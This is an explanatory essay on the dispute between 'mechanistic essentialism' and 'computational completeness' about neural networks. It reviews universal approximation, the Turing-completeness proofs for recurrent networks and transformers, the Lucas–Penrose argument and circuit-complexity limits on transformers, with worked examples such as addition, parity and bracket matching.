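# Can a neural network represent anything computable? The dispute between mechanistic essentialism and computational completeness

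## The two views and the questions they run together

A neural network is a computer program that is trained rather than written line by line. Engineers choose its general design, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its output fits a set of examples. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are neural networks that learn by predicting text. Researchers disagree about what neural networks could ever do, and two positions recur in the dispute. Mechanistic essentialism holds that an ability depends on a particular kind of internal mechanism, and that the mechanisms a network contains limit what it can do. Computational completeness holds that neural networks are a medium that can represent any computable function (any function that some finite step-by-step procedure works out), so no kind of ability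 is out of reach in principle. Both names describe arguments rather than established schools, and many people accept part of each view.

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly over a version of this in December 2025. LeCun, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion". Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that, in theory,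 the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models (large networks that serve as the base for many applications) are both "approximate Turing Machines".

LeCun and Hassabis both used chess as an example. LeCun said that humans are bad at the game because they lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people could invent chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, though he acknowledged that even Magnus Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for a move. They can both be right, because LeCun was talking about what a brain can do with realistic amounts of memory and time, while Hassabis was talking about what it could do without those limits.

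A month after the claim about Turing machines, however, Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the systems of the day were "nowhere near" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. The gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, reasoning and planning (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, though not through models built exactly like the current ones, and thought that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary.

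By October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Nothing in the theory of computation had changed since January. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes part of his growing confidence to the progress of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. That progress is evidence about particular systems. A claim about what networks could compute with unlimited resources doesn't imply any date for AGI.

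### Networks and Turing machines

A neural network consists of many small units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, which is an adjustable number. A unit multiplies its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by the corresponding weights w₁, …, wₙ, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule f, such as "1 if the total reaches a threshold, otherwise 0". Its output, f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), becomes an input to other units. The architecture is the plan that is fixed before the weights have their values. It specifies how many layers of units there are, which connect to which, and whether any output loops back for use at the next step.

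Training usually starts from random weights. It runs the network on some examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats these steps many times. A trained model is the resulting network, with one architecture and one set of weights.

Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from failing to distinguish the architecture from the trained model. An architecture with a billion weights defines an enormous family of possible networks, and a training run selects one. Somebody who says "neural networks can't do this" may mean that no network in the family can, or only that the trained one can't. The first claim is much stronger and needs a different kind of evidence.

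An algorithm is an explicit, step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* gives the school methods for addition, multiplication and division as examples. A function is computable if some finite procedure of this kind produces its output for every input on which the function is defined. In 1936 Alan Turing made this idea exact by describing an imaginary machine. It has an endless tape of cells that can each hold a symbol, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a finite table of instructions. At each step, the machine follows the instruction for its current state and the symbol under the scanner, which specifies whether to write, erase or move, and which state comes next. Turing argued that some machine of this type can replicate any symbolic procedure a human can follow,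 and later writers have almost universally agreed.

An ordinary Turing machine does only the one job its table specifies, such as adding. Turing also proved that a universal machine exists, which reads a coded copy of another machine's table from its own tape and then imitates that machine. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given unlimited time and memory. Real computers fall short only in memory, so a laptop can imitate any Turing machine until its memory runs out.

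Hassabis's phrase supports a claim of generality only if it refers to a universal Turing machine, since even a device that can only add is roughly like some Turing machine. A universal machine does nothing useful without a program. A network has to get its program from training, and a proof that the right program exists does not guarantee that training will find it. The claim that a network can compute anything computable is therefore different from the claim that it can learn anything computable, and Hassabis moves from a machine that illustrates the first claim to the second.

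### The two arguments in outline

The completeness argument has two premises.

1. The ability in question is computable.
2. Neural networks can represent any computable function: for each such function, some network with some setting of its weights computes it.
3. So some neural network has the ability.

The usual argument for the opening premise is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay defending the thesis that AGI is impossible, presents this argument as the main theoretical objection to that thesis. The essay traces the reasoning to the universal approximation theorems, which concern how closely networks can match continuous functions, and in its strongest form to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer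 can simulate any finite physical process. Anyone who rejects the opening premise has to hold that some part of human thought is not computable. The premise about networks rests on theorems that have conditions on memory, size and precision.

The essentialist argument runs as follows.

1. The ability needs a mechanism of kind M.
2. This sort of network lacks M.
3. More of the same training adds no M.
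4. So more of the same training will not give the network the ability.

Writers have proposed many candidates for M. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) mentions three that others have singled out: symbol grounding (a tie between a word and the thing it stands for), causal reasoning, and embodiment. The paper itself argues for a set of requirements, none of which reduces to another, rather than one missing ingredient. LeCun's candidate is a "world model", an internal model that predicts what will happen next and connects cause with effect. His remarks at Davos fit the outline closely: a system must predict the consequences of its actions to act sensibly, LLMs cannot build the model that would let them do so, training on text alone will not supply one, and therefore LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence.

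In each argument, the conclusion follows if the premises hold, and the two conclusions are compatible. Some network may have an ability even if the training now in use will never produce that network. The views conflict only when someone infers too much from one of the arguments. A defender of completeness does this by concluding that a larger run of the present method will produce the ability. An essentialist does it by concluding that no neural network could ever have the ability, when the premises covered only one sort of network and one sort of training.

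The essentialist argument depends on its claim that more training won't help. If the architecture lacks M, so that no setting of the weights would provide it, the claim is true. If only a trained model lacks M, the claim needs separate support, because a network starts with random weights and no useful mechanisms, and training builds the mechanisms it later has. An essentialist who has looked inside a model and found no M must therefore still explain why training on another trillion words would not produce it. LeCun does give a reason, arguing that language is easy and the physical world is not, so text contains too little of what a world model must capture.

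Neither man fits his label neatly. LeCun's new company hopes to learn world models from video, so he objects to LLMs and text rather than to learning machines in general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, doubt that humans are truly general and urge AI researchers to specialise. Yet they replace AGI with the goal of a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. This goal requires an ability to learn and doesn't specify a fixed set of tools.

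Hassabis reasons like an essentialist about present systems. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that the way forward was to combine foundation models with techniques from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, including a form of search that simulates possible future moves (Hindustan Times, *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*). He is in effect proposing an M that foundation models do not yet have enough of. His colleague Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini models, similarly says that reasoning keeps getting more general but the ability to learn from experience is still missing (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*).

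### Four questions about one ability

When people ask whether a neural network "can" do something, they may be asking any of the following.

1. Is the function representable? That is, does some setting of the weights compute it?
2. Is it efficiently representable? Does some setting compute it at a size, depth and precision that engineers could build?
3. Is it learnable? Would the training procedure find such weights with a feasible amount of data and computing power?
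4. Has this trained model learned it?

For a network that someone has built and trained, a yes to any of these questions implies a yes to those above it, and a no implies a no to those below it. A yes does not settle the questions below it, nor does a no settle those above it. The completeness argument is about what a network can represent, while most essentialist evidence is about what a particular trained model has or has not learned. Addition of whole numbers of any length shows how much the two can differ, because the procedure is short and familiar.

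The school method of addition works from right to left, one column at a time. In each column, it adds the two digits and the carry from the previous column, which is 0 or 1. If the sum s is 10 or more, it writes s − 10 and carries 1; otherwise it writes s and carries 0. For 478 + 256, the columns give 14 (write 4, carry 1), then 13 (write 3, carry 1), then 7, so the answer is 734. There are 100 possible pairs of digits and 2 possible carries, so a table of 200 lines covers every case, however long the numbers are. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) points out that the same holds for Turing machines generally, because each step depends only on the state and the symbol under the head, not on where the head is along the tape. A finite table can therefore serve tapes of every length.

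A network with two units can represent this procedure, processing one column per step. The carry unit receives a, b and its own previous output c, each with a weight of 1, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. The digit unit receives the same three numbers with the same weights, plus the new carry with a weight of −10, and outputs the total itself. In the rightmost column of the example, the carry unit receives 8 + 6 + 0 = 14 and outputs 1, and the digit unit outputs 14 − 10 = 4. With a final column of zeros to output the last carry, these seven weights and one threshold can add numbers of any length, as long as something outside the network stores the digits and feeds them in.

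Any physical device will run out of storage or time if the numbers are long enough, but that seems a poor reason to deny that it computes addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a parallel argument from 1972 by the philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, who held that people have only finitely many thoughts because their lifespan and memory are limited, not because a psychological law restricts which thoughts they can have. The loop does matter, however, because a network whose signals pass once through a fixed stack of layers cannot send the carry back through the same layers. Whether one such network can add numbers of every length depends on the details of its architecture.

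Whether a network can represent a function efficiently is a separate question. One could also build an adder that stores the answer to every possible sum, but it would need 10²⁰ entries for numbers of up to ten digits and 10⁴⁰ for numbers of up to twenty. This network and the two-unit network compute the same function over that range, so either would satisfy a theorem that guarantees only that some network exists. Addition has a short procedure, so a network can represent it efficiently. Nobody knows a comparably short procedure for perfect play in chess. Perfect play is computable, because the game is finite and a machine could in principle search all of it, but the search is far too large for any machine that people could build. LeCun's remark about tree exploration, which concerns efficiency, is compatible with the claim that brains are Turing machines in theory, but it gives a good reason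 to doubt that we can learn much from that claim about what brains do well.

Whether training would find the two-unit solution, or an equivalent one, depends on the examples and the learning procedure. Training data are finite, so they contain a longest sum. If that sum has twenty digits, the function "add correctly" fits all the data, but so does "add correctly up to twenty digits and ignore carries after that". More examples within twenty digits can't distinguish the two. Which one training finds depends on the procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This bias depends heavily on the architecture.

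*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* reports a related result for reversing strings rather than adding. The experimenters designed a memory in advance, based on a theory of how brains store locations, and trained only the controller that operates it. After training on strings of at most five symbols, and with a larger memory attached, the system reversed a string of a million symbols without error. A version trained on strings of up to 40 symbols solved tasks that, according to the paper, no LSTM or Transformer solves (two widely used architectures, the second of which underlies today's language models). The result comes from one paper, but it shows that a handful of short examples can be enough to learn a rule that applies to inputs of any length when the architecture suits the rule.

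The experiment does not favour either side, since they agree about the facts and differ over how much a built-in memory should count as "the mechanism". An essentialist will say that the right kind of memory had to be there first, and that training did not put it there. A defender of completeness will say that the memory was general-purpose and contained nothing about reversal, and that ordinary training supplied the rest.

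The remaining question concerns a model that somebody has actually trained. High scores can mislead here, because a heuristic (a simple rule that is right on some inputs and wrong on others) may pass for the full procedure. Suppose a network's weights implement a shortcut for addition in which a column receives a carry whenever the two digits in the column to its right sum to 10 or more. The shortcut fails only when those two digits sum to exactly 9 and a carry from further right brings the total to 10. With digits drawn at random, it gives the right answer for 91% of sums of three-digit numbers, about 65% with ten digits, 40% with twenty, and less than 1% with a hundred. Somebody who tested the network on short sums would conclude that it had more or less learned to add. A sum such as 99,999 + 1 would expose the shortcut, because a single carry has to pass through every column.

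In New Delhi, Hassabis described similar unevenness in current models, which he called "jagged intelligences". He said they can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes on elementary mathematics if someone poses the question in a certain way. These mistakes have several possible explanations. The model may contain a shortcut like the one above, or it may contain a sound procedure that the odd wording fails to trigger, and we can't tell which from the errors alone. A wrong answer shows at most that this model did not carry out the procedure on this prompt. Other weights in the same architecture might do so, and the two-unit network shows that, for addition, such weights exist in at least one architecture.

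## What the universality theorems prove

Two families of theorems support the premise that networks can represent any computable function, and people sometimes cite one where they need the other. Universal approximation theorems cover continuous functions of a fixed number of inputs on a bounded region, while Turing-completeness theorems cover procedures that must work on inputs of every length. Addition and most tasks people associate with general ability have no maximum input length, so the completeness argument needs a Turing-completeness theorem, although the approximation theorem is probably more famous.

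### Approximation on a bounded region

Consider a network with a single layer of units between its inputs and its output. If this layer has N units, the network computes

g(x) = c₁f(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_N f(w_N·x + b_N).

Here x is the list of inputs, wᵢ·x is the weighted sum that unit i receives, bᵢ is an adjustable constant, f is the fixed rule that all the units apply, and cᵢ is the weight on unit i's output. The universal approximation theorem applies to any continuous function F, any closed and bounded region, such as the interval from 0 to 1, and any permitted error ε, however small. It states that some number of units and some setting of the weights make g(x) differ from F(x) by less than ε everywhere in the region. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with two colleagues proved versions of the theorem in 1988 and 1989. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that,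 for a continuous f, the theorem holds exactly when f is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding units cannot raise the degree of g above that of f. If f squares its input, for example, g has degree at most 2, so its curve has at most one bend.

A small example shows how the approximation works. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph of ReLU(x − 0.3) is therefore flat up to x = 0.3 and then rises with slope 1, and adding this unit to a sum puts a corner in the graph at 0.3. Ten such units imitate x² between 0 and 1:

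g(x) = 0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.9).

The graph of g has ten straight pieces with slopes 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, …, 1.9, and it meets the curve x² at 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Between two neighbouring meeting points a and b, the gap g(x) − x² equals (x − a)(b − x). The gap is largest halfway between them, at 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. At x = 0.35, for instance, g(x) is 0.125 and x² is 0.1225. With N pieces the maximum error is 1/(4N²), so 500 units reduce it to one millionth. The same method works for any continuous function of one variable on a closed interval, because sufficiently short straight pieces can follow it as closely as desired.

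Outside the interval, the approximation fails. The last piece continues with slope 1.9, so at x = 2 g gives 1 + 1.9 = 2.9 instead of 4, and at x = 10 it gives 18.1 instead of 100. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the chosen region. Ten more units would extend the good fit to x = 2, but not beyond. A ReLU network of this form has finitely many corners and is a straight line after the last one, so no finite number of units will make it follow x² along the whole line. A single squaring unit computes x² exactly for every x, even though squaring units fail the condition of the theorem, so being able to approximate everything on a bounded region is a separate property from continuing correctly outside it.

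The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that any procedure can find it. Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 is zero except for a narrow spike of height 1/n at x = 1/n for each program n that halts. The spikes shrink towards zero, so the curve is continuous and the theorem applies. A network can come within 0.01 of the curve by getting the first hundred possible spikes right, and some network does this. But no procedure could produce a suitable network for every permitted error, because those networks would reveal whether each program halts. Universal approximation therefore covers some functions that are not computable, but not a task as simple as adding numbers of unlimited length.

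The theorem also assumes a fixed number of inputs. A network with twenty input units for digits cannot take a twenty-first digit. One could choose a bigger network for each length, but the theorem doesn't rule out that each network is just a giant table of answers, like the table of sums in the previous section. Showing that networks can carry out general procedures requires a different kind of result.

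### Recurrent networks and inputs of any length

A procedure that handles inputs of any length may need more storage as the input grows. McCulloch and Pitts, who first related neural networks to Turing machines, provided this storage by adding a tape. Their 1943 paper, *A Logical Calculus of Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, describes nets of all-or-none neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't at a given moment. They remarked that a net with a tape, scanners and the means to move them can compute the same numbers as a Turing machine, and that nets with loops but no tape can compute only some of these numbers.

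Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that later authors have often credited McCulloch and Pitts with proving that networks alone can do whatever a digital computer can. They gave no such proof, and they said that without a tape their nets were weaker than Turing machines. A net of ten all-or-none units, for example, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states, so it cannot keep a count that may go past that number. The two-unit adder of the previous section also relies on something outside the net to store the digits.

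Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, removed the external tape. Their units can output any fraction between 0 and 1, and the network stores its memory in the digits of these fractions. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then changes any sum below 0 to 0 and any sum above 1 to 1. The network is recurrent, meaning the units' values at one step feed into the next.

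They began by replacing the tape with two stacks. A stack is a pile of symbols in which a machine can read, remove ("pop") or add ("push") a symbol only at the top. One stack holds the tape to the left of the scanner and the other holds the rest, with the symbols nearest the scanner on top. To move the scanner to the right, the machine pops a symbol from the right-hand stack and pushes it onto the left-hand one. A device with two stacks and a finite table of instructions can therefore do anything that a Turing machine can.

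Siegelmann and Sontag stored a stack of bits in one fraction, q, so that the stack operations become simple arithmetic. The i-th bit from the top contributes 1/4ⁱ if it is 0 and 3/4ⁱ if it is 1. The stack 1, 0, with the 1 on top, becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, and an empty stack is 0.

- To read the top bit, compute 4q − 2 and clip it. For 13/16 this gives 1.25, which clips to 1.
- To pop, compute 4q − (2·top + 1). This gives 3.25 − 3 = 1/4, the code for a stack that contains only a 0.
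- To push a bit a, compute q/4 + (2a + 1)/4. Pushing the 1 back gives 1/16 + 3/4 = 13/16 again.
- To test whether the stack is empty, clip 4q. The result is 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other.

In the base-4 code, every stack with a 0 on top is encoded as a number between 1/4 and 1/2, and every stack with a 1 on top as a number between 3/4 and 1. Because these ranges are at least 1/4 apart, clipping 4q − 2 returns exactly the top bit. Ordinary binary fractions would not work because they leave no such gap. The stack 1, 0, 0, 0 would be 0.5 and the stack 0, 1, 1, 1 would be 0.4375, and the difference shrinks towards zero for longer stacks of this kind, so no unit with fixed weights could reliably tell a top bit of 1 from a top bit of 0.

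The network must also pop only when its instructions call for it. The obvious way to arrange this is to multiply the value of the stack by a control signal c, which is 1 for "pop" and 0 for "leave alone", and another researcher, Jordan Pollack, had conjectured that a universal network needs such multiplications. Siegelmann and Sontag managed with sums and clipping. Writing σ for the clipping rule, the new value of the stack is

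σ( σ(4q − 2·top + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c) ).

Clipping lets c determine whether the stack is popped or left unchanged. Suppose q = 13/16 and the top bit is 1. If c = 1, the first inner term is 1/4 and the second is negative, so the second clips to 0 and the stack becomes 1/4, the correct result of a pop. If c = 0, the first term is −2.75 and clips to 0, while the second is 13/16, so the stack stays the same.

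With these parts, they proved that for every function a Turing machine computes, some finite recurrent network with rational weights (ratios of whole numbers) computes it too. The network takes about four steps for each step of the machine, plus time to read the input. One network of 1,058 units simulates a universal Turing machine, and Siegelmann (1999) lists later estimates of 886, 96 and finally 25 units. The program arrives as part of the input, so a single small network can compute every computable function, given the right program, without changing its weights. Neither its size nor its weights depend on the length of the input. This result is much closer than universal approximation to what the completeness argument requires.

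The theorem depends heavily on the kind of numbers the network uses. Each bit on a stack adds two binary digits to q, and the proof sets no limit on the number of digits, but no physical network could store unlimited digits. If the units have hard thresholds and can output only 0 or 1, the network has only the power of a McCulloch–Pitts net without a tape. If the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, the network becomes too powerful, because one weight with infinitely many digits could encode the answer to the halting question for every program. Siegelmann and Sontag restricted their weights to rational numbers for this reason. In other work, Siegelmann reports a universal network whose units follow a smooth S-shaped curve, again assuming that no noise disturbs the values.

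### Transformers that write down their steps

Today's language models are transformers rather than recurrent networks of this kind. A transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in a text. In an operation called attention, the network scores each position's query against the keys of other positions, then averages their values, giving more weight to values with higher scores. The layers contain no loop, but the network produces its output piece by piece and uses everything it has already produced as input for the next piece, which creates a loop around the whole network.

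Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that this outer loop is enough, under certain assumptions. They first showed that a transformer with no information about the order of its inputs gives the same output for any two strings that contain each letter in the same proportion. Such a network cannot tell whether a string has an even number of a's, because it gives the same output for "ab" and "aabb". Real transformers add a positional encoding, a vector that marks each position, and Pérez and colleagues showed that with this addition a transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

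Each output vector of their transformer contains the machine's state and the symbol under the scanner at one step. The transformer doesn't keep a copy of the tape, and it computes the next vector as follows.

1. It looks up the instruction for the current state and symbol, which gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
2. It averages all the moves so far to find out where the scanner now is. After the moves +1, +1 and −1, for example, the average is 1/3 over three steps, so the scanner is one cell to the right of where it started.
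3. It attends to the most recent step at which the scanner stood on this cell and copies the symbol that the machine wrote then. If there was no such step, it takes the symbol from the original input or uses a blank.

The construction needs one layer to process the input and three to produce the output. The vectors have 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries, where |Q| is the number of states and |Σ| the number of symbols, so a machine with 6 states and 5 symbols needs 43. The proof assumes "hard" attention, in which only the best-scoring positions count, whereas real transformers usually spread their attention over all positions. It also assumes exact fractions. An average over t steps has t in its denominator, so longer computations need more digits. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their transformer is no longer Turing complete at fixed precision, because it then has only finitely many different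 position markers and the trouble with "ab" and "aabb" comes back.

Some transformers with fixed precision can still be Turing complete if they produce a chain of thought, as language models often do, by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back as input. According to Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, Li and Wang proved in 2025 that a transformer with a constant number of weights, each with a constant number of bits, can simulate any Turing machine if it writes enough intermediate steps and has a long enough context window (the text it can read at once). Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, attributes a similar result to Jiang and colleagues, also from 2025.

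Li and Wang's proof uses Post machines, which are as powerful as Turing machines but keep their memory in a queue. Text in a sliding window behaves like a queue, since new symbols enter at one end and old ones drop out at the other. To change one symbol in the middle, the model has to write out the whole queue again with that change. If the machine uses s cells of memory, each step requires writing about s symbols. A machine that uses a thousand cells and runs for a million steps would require about a billion symbols.

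The table follows the comparison in Bates. It compares these proofs and adds a 2021 construction by Wei, Chen and Ma that represents positions as binary numbers. Here t is the simulated machine's running time, s is the memory it uses, and n is the length of the input.

| Proof | Digits per number | Length of vectors | Context window | Outputs per machine step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | grow with s | constant | none | none |
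| Pérez and colleagues | grow with log t | constant | n + t | 1 |
| Wei, Chen and Ma | constant | grows with log t | n + t | 1 |
| Li and Wang | constant | constant | s | s |

Every row of the table includes something that grows, because a Turing machine's tape has no end and any network that imitates it needs somewhere to store an unlimited amount of data. The proofs store this data either in the digits of a number or in text that the network reads back. Li and Wang's version is closest to how people use language models, because the weights stay the same for every input and only the text gets longer.

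The size of the networks in these proofs depends on the procedure they carry out, not on the range of inputs. By contrast, a network that approximates x² with straight pieces needs more units as the interval widens. Musat makes the relationship between size and procedure exact for one design, a network that applies the same transformer block repeatedly and adds one blank position at each step. Its weights have constant precision, but its intermediate values can be exact fractions. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a computable function that is defined on every input. Musat proves that the smallest possible total size of the weights approaches K/log₂K as K grows. If the only permitted weights are −1, 0 and 1, this total is the number of nonzero weights. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would then need roughly 50,000 nonzero weights, assuming the formula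 is already accurate at that length.

### Compiling a program into weights

These proofs specify networks that need no training, and Bates has implemented two of them in a software library. The user supplies the instruction table of a Turing machine, and the library sets the weights of a network that carries out those instructions, as a compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular processor.

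Bates's main example is a machine that checks whether parentheses are balanced. It moves right until it finds a closing parenthesis, replaces it with an asterisk, then moves left to the nearest opening parenthesis and replaces that too. It repeats this until no closing parentheses remain, then makes a final pass to look for unmatched opening ones. The machine has 6 states, 5 symbols and 11 instructions, and it accepts the input "()" after nine steps.

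One of these instructions applies when the machine is in state R (moving right) and reads ")". The machine then writes an asterisk, moves left and goes into state M (looking for a match). Let r be 1 if the machine is in state R and 0 otherwise, and let p be 1 if the symbol is ")" and 0 otherwise. The unit ReLU(r + p − 1) outputs 1 only if both are 1. Connections with a weight of 1 lead from this unit to "next state M", "write an asterisk" and "move left". The network has 30 such units, one for each combination of a state and a symbol, so anyone can read the whole instruction table from the weights. Exactly one of these units is active at each step.

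The rest of the transformer consists of similar parts. Some units form binary adders that update the scanner's position, and attention layers find the last symbol written at that position by comparing binary digits. These layers use ordinary soft attention, but Bates multiplies the scores by 9,999, so practically all the weight falls on the best match. The important values are all 0 or 1, which standard 32-bit arithmetic handles exactly. The user has to set a maximum number of steps in advance, 100 in the example, and a longer run requires longer vectors. Each compiled transformer is therefore a finite device, and only the whole family of them covers every Turing machine.

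The library can also build a recurrent network of Siegelmann and Sontag's type, finding some of the weights by solving a system of linear equations. The equations come from the complete list of the machine's possible situations, so the library calculates these weights from the program rather than learning them from examples. In the more compact version, rounding errors make the fractions unreliable after about nine pops.

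Compiled networks refute the strong essentialist claim that neural networks by their nature can only associate patterns and never follow an exact rule. The parenthesis checker follows an exact rule, and it is built from the same kinds of units and attention layers as a language model. An essentialist who says that "this sort of network lacks M" must therefore mean something else, perhaps that M is absent from a particular trained model, would take too many resources to build, or is not computable. However, a defender of completeness cannot credit training for these networks, because a person wrote the algorithm.

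### Whether the ability is computable

All the Turing-completeness theorems show only that if a function is computable, some network computes it. No theorem about networks can establish whether mathematical insight or common sense is a computable function.

The condition excludes most functions, because most are not computable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs can be put in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no such list can match every function from whole numbers to 0 and 1. The halting problem is one example of an uncomputable function. A network with rational weights cannot solve it, because a Turing machine could simulate the network, and no Turing machine can solve the halting problem.

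The premise is trivially true in one sense, because a table of answers can compute any function with finitely many possible inputs. People live for a limited time and can distinguish only so many signals, so in principle a table could reproduce everything a person would ever say in reply to anything. But nobody could build such a table, and the argument would apply to any finite creature regardless of how it thinks. To be useful, the premise has to claim that some reasonably compact procedure produces the ability. Essentialists who stress symbol grounding would object even to this, because a tie between a word and a thing is not just a function from inputs to outputs.

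The usual support for the premise is that brains are physical systems. McCulloch and Pitts had already concluded from their nets that any number an organism can compute is computable in Turing's sense. Their inference depends on the accuracy of their model of the neuron. Siegelmann and Sontag's result about real weights shows how it could fail, since a brain that used quantities with infinitely many exact digits might compute things no Turing machine can. Brains seem unlikely to have such precision. Musat cites estimates that a synapse, the connection between two neurons, stores only 4 to 5 bits, and noise would presumably obscure any finer detail.

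The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known argument against the premise in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books of 1989 and 1994. It relies on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system S that contains basic arithmetic and whose theorems a machine could list, Gödel showed how to construct a true sentence G that S cannot prove. If S proved exactly the arithmetic that some human mathematician can prove, she could still follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so she could establish something that S cannot. Since S could be any such system, Lucas and Penrose conclude that no machine can match her.

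The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and S can prove this conditional statement too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. If S describes all of her mathematical reasoning, it is a very complicated system. She has no obvious way to find out which system it is, let alone prove it consistent, and mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves. Penrose answered that they can recognise and correct such mistakes, but that doesn't prove their methods are consistent. Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument think it fails. Its failure means that Gödel's theorem gives no reason to deny that human mathematical ability is computable, though it doesn't establish that the ability is computable.

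## What a finite network cannot compute

A transformer that must answer without writing intermediate steps lacks the growing memory on which the completeness proofs rely. It passes the input through its layers once, and the number of layers is the same however long the input is. A longer input gets more work in each layer, because the transformer compares each position with the others, but all of that work happens in parallel.

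A single pass of this kind is not Turing complete. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a Turing machine can simulate one pass over n symbols in roughly n² steps. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time, so some problems solvable in n³ steps cannot be solved in n². No single pass can solve those problems for inputs of every length, whatever its weights.

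Still, a fixed stack of layers can in principle add numbers of any length, provided it has enough precision to tell the positions apart. Whether a column receives a carry depends on the nearest column to its right whose two digits do not sum to 9. If those digits sum to 10 or more, a carry arrives, and otherwise none does. In 99,999 + 1, that column is the rightmost one for all the others, where 9 + 1 = 10 produces a carry. Attention can do this look-up for all the columns at once, so the layers don't have to work through them in order, even when a carry passes through every column.

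### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists describe these limits with Boolean circuits. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes some bits and outputs one bit. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that families of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the depth is the same for every length and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the length. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) k of their inputs are 1.

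The parity problem is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. For each odd number k, one threshold gate can check that the string has at least k 1s, another can check that it has at most k, and an AND gate combines their answers. An OR gate then outputs 1 if any of the AND gates does. This circuit uses about 1,500 gates for a string of 1,000 bits and about 1.5 million for a string of a million bits, but its depth is always three, so parity is in TC⁰. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC⁰.

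Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with hard attention cannot solve parity at every length. In his version of hard attention, each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. One can therefore choose a few input symbols that score so highly that the heads in the first layer read almost nothing else, and then do the same for the next layer. Hahn showed that fixing, say, 10% of the symbols in the right way leaves an output that depends on at most c of the others, where c is the same for every length. If the string is long enough, some free symbol has no effect on the output, so the network gives the same answer when that symbol is flipped, even though the parity changes.

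The same argument applies to checking whether brackets match, but not to checking whether a string contains any 0s, because one attention head can detect a 0. The bracket result depends on unlimited nesting, since *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) gives a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers that recognises brackets nested at most D deep.

Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention, which real transformers use. Changing one symbol in an input of length n shifts the final activations by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, so the network's confidence on parity approaches chance as strings get longer. It could still classify every string correctly. Hahn explains that ruling out perfect accuracy for tasks of this kind could settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

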